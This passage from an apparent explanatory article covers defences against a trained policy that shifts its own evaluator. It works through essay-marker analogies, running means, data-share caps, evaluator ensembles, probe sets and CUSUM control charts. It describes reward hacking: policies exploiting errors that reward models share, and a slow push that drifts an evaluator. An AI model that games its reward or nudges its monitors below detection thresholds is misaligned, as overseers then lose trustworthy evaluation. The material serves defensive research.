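- The leakage can switch on only outside a trusted range, as in *Regret Analysis*. If the marker trusts any normal between 450 and 550 words, he can learn a true correction within that range in full. The pupils can still push him to 550, where a pull of 0.5 towards 500 exceeds their push of 20.
- The strength of the leakage can vary with the current error, a version that *Scalability Concept for Predictable Closed-Loop Response of Adaptive Controllers* (2014) calls *e-modification*. The pull then weakens as the error shrinks, though the ordinary scatter between essays would keep some of it active.
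- A *dead zone* makes the learner ignore small errors. If the marker ignored average differences of less than 25 words, his pupils' 20 extra words would have no effect, but neither would a true correction of 20 words.

### Giving each new item less weight

A running mean gives every item the same weight, so each new item counts for less as the total grows. Suppose the mean already includes 1,000 items, and each new one can lie at most one unit from the current mean. The first new item can then move the mean by at most 1/1,001, the next by 1/1,002, and so on. Together, 9,000 new items can move it by at most about ln(10,000/1,000), or 2.3 units. With a constant step size of 0.001, 9,000 items under the same limit could move the average by 9 units.

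If one unit is the pupils' 20 words, the running mean moves the marker from 500 to 546 words, while the constant step moves him to 680. The pupils would have to write about 8.1 million essays to move the running mean to 680. If the marker had used the same rule but started without any essays, they would have needed only about 4,550, so most of the protection comes from the 1,000 trustworthy essays he started with.

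The calculation fails if new items can lie at any distance from the mean, because one extreme item could move it a long way. Developers can impose a limit by discarding or trimming items that are too far away.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove bounds of this kind for programs that flag unusual data by its distance from the average of past data. The distance the average can be pushed grows only logarithmically with the number of new items if the program keeps all past data, but in proportion to that number if its memory has a fixed size. They point out, however, that a program that keeps everything also loses its ability to follow legitimate changes.

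The marker would have that problem too. Once his running mean includes 10,000 essays averaging 500 words, he needs another 10,000 essays of 600 words to move the mean halfway to 600. With a constant step size of 0.001, he needs about 690. Pooling all past comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues did, has the same tradeoff if it continues for many rounds.

### Capping the policy's share of the data

Developers can also limit the policy to a share ν of the evaluator's data and draw the rest from a source that the policy can't influence. Suppose the independent essays average a words and the pupils still write s words more than the marker's current normal. The average essay he reads is then ν(w + s) + (1 − ν)a words long, and his average change per update is

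η[νs − (1 − ν)(w − a)].

This is zero when

w − a = νs/(1 − ν).

With s = 20, the pupils can hold him 5 words too high if they write a fifth of the essays, 20 if they write half, and 180 if they write nine-tenths. Kloft and Laskov derive a limit with the same factor, ν/(1 − ν).

Dividing the average change by ν shows that the independent data act as an anchor of strength (1 − ν)/ν. This anchor is the average of fresh data, so it can move when the truth changes. If a new syllabus raises the average length of the independent essays from 500 to 600 words, the marker's resting point also rises by 100 words.

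Counting items can understate the policy's influence. Suppose a reward model fits a straight line relating an answer's length to its score, with an empty answer scoring zero. Least-squares fitting weights each answer by the square of its length. If a tenth of the answers are ten times as long as the rest, they supply about 92 per cent of the total weight. Developers therefore need to cap the policy's share of this weight as well as its share of the items.

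The independent data can also miss the cases that the policy now produces. If the data contain only short essays, a marker who fits a straight line may keep misjudging the long essays his pupils now write. Raising ν gives him more data on long essays but also gives the pupils more influence. A more flexible model reduces this tradeoff.

### Scoring pessimistically

Other safeguards leave the evaluator's update rule alone and change the scores that the policy trains on, so the policy is rewarded less for producing data that push the evaluator. Gauthier and colleagues do this by adding a correction to the policy's objective. Another method is to take the lowest score from several evaluators, as Fujimoto and colleagues did with two critics.

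Suppose an answer is worth 2 points and three reward models give it 5, 2 and 1. Their average is 2.7 and their minimum is 1, so under either one the policy gains little by exploiting the first model's mistake. Now suppose all three also add 4 undeserved points for the answer's confident tone. Their scores become 9, 6 and 5, and even the minimum is 3 points too high. The scores differ by as much as before, so disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the error they share.

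Averaging has the same limitation. If each of K evaluators has error variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With ρ = 0.5, ten evaluators reduce the variance to 0.55s², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5s². Averaging over evaluators does not remove the errors they share, just as averaging over time does not remove a constant push.

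*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes shared errors that affect all answers to a question equally from those that depend on the answer. Adding 3 points to every answer doesn't change the policy's choice among them. But if every evaluator adds 3 points only to confident answers, the policy can exploit the error, and averaging the evaluators doesn't remove it.

Experiments with language models support this. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that training against several reward models reduced overoptimisation. Reward models that differed from the start of pretraining, their initial general training on text, worked better together than those that differed only in fine-tuning. But the policy still exploited some error patterns that all the reward models shared.

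*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model on evaluators' judgements of its answers instead of on correct answers. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one, but adding evaluators did not prevent the collapse seen with a single evaluator. Late in training, the reward still kept rising while accuracy on school-level mathematics problems fell.

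Shared errors are especially concerning if developers retrain all the evaluators on the same policy's outputs, because this can push them all in the same direction. Evaluators trained on different data or by different methods are more likely to make different mistakes. Taking the minimum of their scores also penalises good but unfamiliar answers, since one evaluator is likely to underrate them.

### A fixed set of questions with trusted labels

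Developers can detect movement in the evaluator by using it to score a *probe set*, a fixed collection of cases with labels they trust, at regular intervals. A change in the scores shows that the evaluator has moved, and a change in its agreement with the labels shows whether it has become more or less accurate on those cases.

Testing an evaluator on the same cases each time makes small changes in its accuracy easier to see. Suppose it is right on 80 per cent of 400 cases. If developers drew new cases at each check, chance would give its accuracy a standard error of 2 percentage points, which could hide a small decline. With fixed cases, any difference in accuracy between two versions of the evaluator comes from the evaluator, unless its scores are random. A decline measured this way may still be specific to those 400 cases.

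The probe set has to cover the kinds of output the policy now produces. If the marker's probes are all old essays of about 500 words, he may mark them perfectly while misjudging 680-word essays. Developers can add carefully labeled recent outputs, but they should report results on the old and new probes separately, because a changing mixture would make the results harder to compare over time.

Developers also need to keep the probe set out of training. If they run many versions of a policy and keep the one whose evaluator scores best on the probes, they create an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Repeated selection would favour evaluators that do well on the probes, even if they do badly elsewhere.

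### Measuring how the distance grows

Without labels, developers can still look for a sustained push by tracking how the evaluator's distance from its starting point grows. After n updates, a push contributes ηbn to that distance and noise contributes about ησ√n, both for the learner with no pull back described earlier and for a moving average early on.

Running the evaluator at two step sizes and comparing how far it moves in the same number of updates doesn't distinguish noise from a sustained push. Movement from either is proportional to the step size η, so a run with a tenth of the step size moves a tenth as far in both cases.

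Developers can instead keep η fixed and vary n. If they make the run four times as long, a push moves the evaluator four times as far, but noise moves it only about twice as far. With b = 0.2, σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the typical total distance grows from 0.22 after 100 updates to 0.82 after 400. That is a factor of 3.7, which is close to four, so most of the movement comes from the push.

They can also compare two step sizes at equal values of ηn. A push contributes 0.8 after either 400 updates at η = 0.01 or 4,000 at η = 0.001. Noise contributes 0.2 in the first run and 0.06 in the second. If the evaluator moves about as far in both runs, a push is the more likely explanation.

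*On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion, 2020) uses this growth to decide when to reduce a step size. The method plots the squared distance from the starting point against the number of updates, n, on logarithmic scales. In the simplified problem the paper analyses, steady progress makes the squared distance grow in proportion to n², a slope of 2, and noise makes it grow in proportion to n, a slope of 1. Once the learner has settled, the slope is zero. In experiments on a standard classification method, the slope averaged about 2 early on.

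A test that Georg Pflug proposed in 1983 checks whether consecutive updates tend to point the same way. Pesme and colleagues prove that it fails even on simple problems. It needs more than about 1/η² updates to give a reliable answer, but the learner settles after about 1/η. At η = 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 updates compared with 100. *Coupling-based Convergence Diagnostic and Stepsize Scheme for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that a later, more robust test based on gradients tends to respond too late rather than too early.

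Measurements of distance can also mislead. A slope of zero may mean that the evaluator never had far to go, or that it has already moved as far as the push will take it. Random influences that change slowly can look like a push for a long time. A single run can also drift far by chance, so developers need to average over several runs or many parameters. When two runs use different step sizes, the policy may respond differently in each, which changes the push.

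### Control charts

Factories have long needed to detect small, lasting changes in noisy measurements. The simplest tool, the *Shewhart chart*, raises an alarm when a single measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its target. It detects large changes quickly but small ones slowly, because it tests each measurement separately.

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Let y be the number of standard deviations by which the latest measurement exceeds its target. The chart updates a running total C by

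C ← max(0, C + y − k)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second total watches for decreases. Subtracting k makes the total fall back towards zero when nothing has changed. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that setting k to half the shift one wants to detect gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms.

S. W. Roberts introduced the moving-average chart in 1959. It raises an alarm when an exponential average of the measurements moves too far from the target. Lucas and Saccucci, in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit Roberts with showing by simulation that the chart is useful for detecting small shifts. Averaging filters out noise but not a lasting push, which leaves a slow evaluator exposed to the push but also makes the push visible on the chart.

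The usual measure of such a chart is its *average run length*, the average number of measurements before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives these figures for a CUSUM with k = ½ and h = 5 and a moving average with a step size of 0.2:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | Moving average |
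|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The charts that accumulate evidence detect a shift of one standard deviation with about a quarter as many measurements as the Shewhart chart, and they give fewer false alarms. In the chapter's simulated example, the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth measurement. None of the measurements up to the fifteenth crosses the Shewhart limits, but the CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth.

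The chapter also describes starting C at h/2 instead of zero, which makes the chart more sensitive just after a restart. This shortens the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.35 measurements, but it also shortens the average time to a false alarm from 465 to 430 measurements. Developers could start C at h/2 after resetting or retraining an evaluator, when they don't yet know whether the correction has worked.

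The pupils' push of a fifth of a standard deviation is smaller than any shift in the table. By a standard approximation, the CUSUM above would take about 190 measurements to detect it. A chart tuned to that push, with k = 0.1 and h raised to about 14.5 to keep false alarms equally rare, would take about 110. After 110 essays, a marker with η = 0.001 has moved only a tenth of the way to his pupils' new average, while one with η = 0.01 has moved two-thirds of the way. Slow updating is therefore much more useful when somebody is monitoring the incoming data.

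The chart needs a fixed target. If the marker measures each essay against the original 500 words, the difference grows as his pupils write more. If he measures against his current normal, their essays are always about 20 words over, and the chart can't show that both he and they are moving. A target that he updates from recent essays has the same problem, because it rises with the essays' length.

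The run lengths apply to independent measurements with a known spread. Outputs from successive versions of one policy may resemble each other, which can cause more false alarms. Monitoring many quantities also raises the number of false alarms. With 100 independent charts, each giving a false alarm once in 465 measurements, developers would see a false alarm about every five rounds of measurement.

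Neither a chart nor a distance test can show that a movement is wrong. When Pesme and colleagues trained an image classifier, its test accuracy stopped rising after about 50 passes through the data, but its parameters kept moving away from their starting point until about pass 150. Reducing the step size at pass 50 led to lower final accuracy than waiting, so the later movement was useful.

After an alarm, somebody therefore has to judge the outputs directly. A colleague could mark a sample of the pupils' recent essays without seeing the marker's scores. If her marks agree with his new standard, he may have learned something true, but if they agree with his old one, his pupils have probably pushed his standard in the wrong direction. She needs more time for each essay than he had, because otherwise an essay that misled him may mislead her too.
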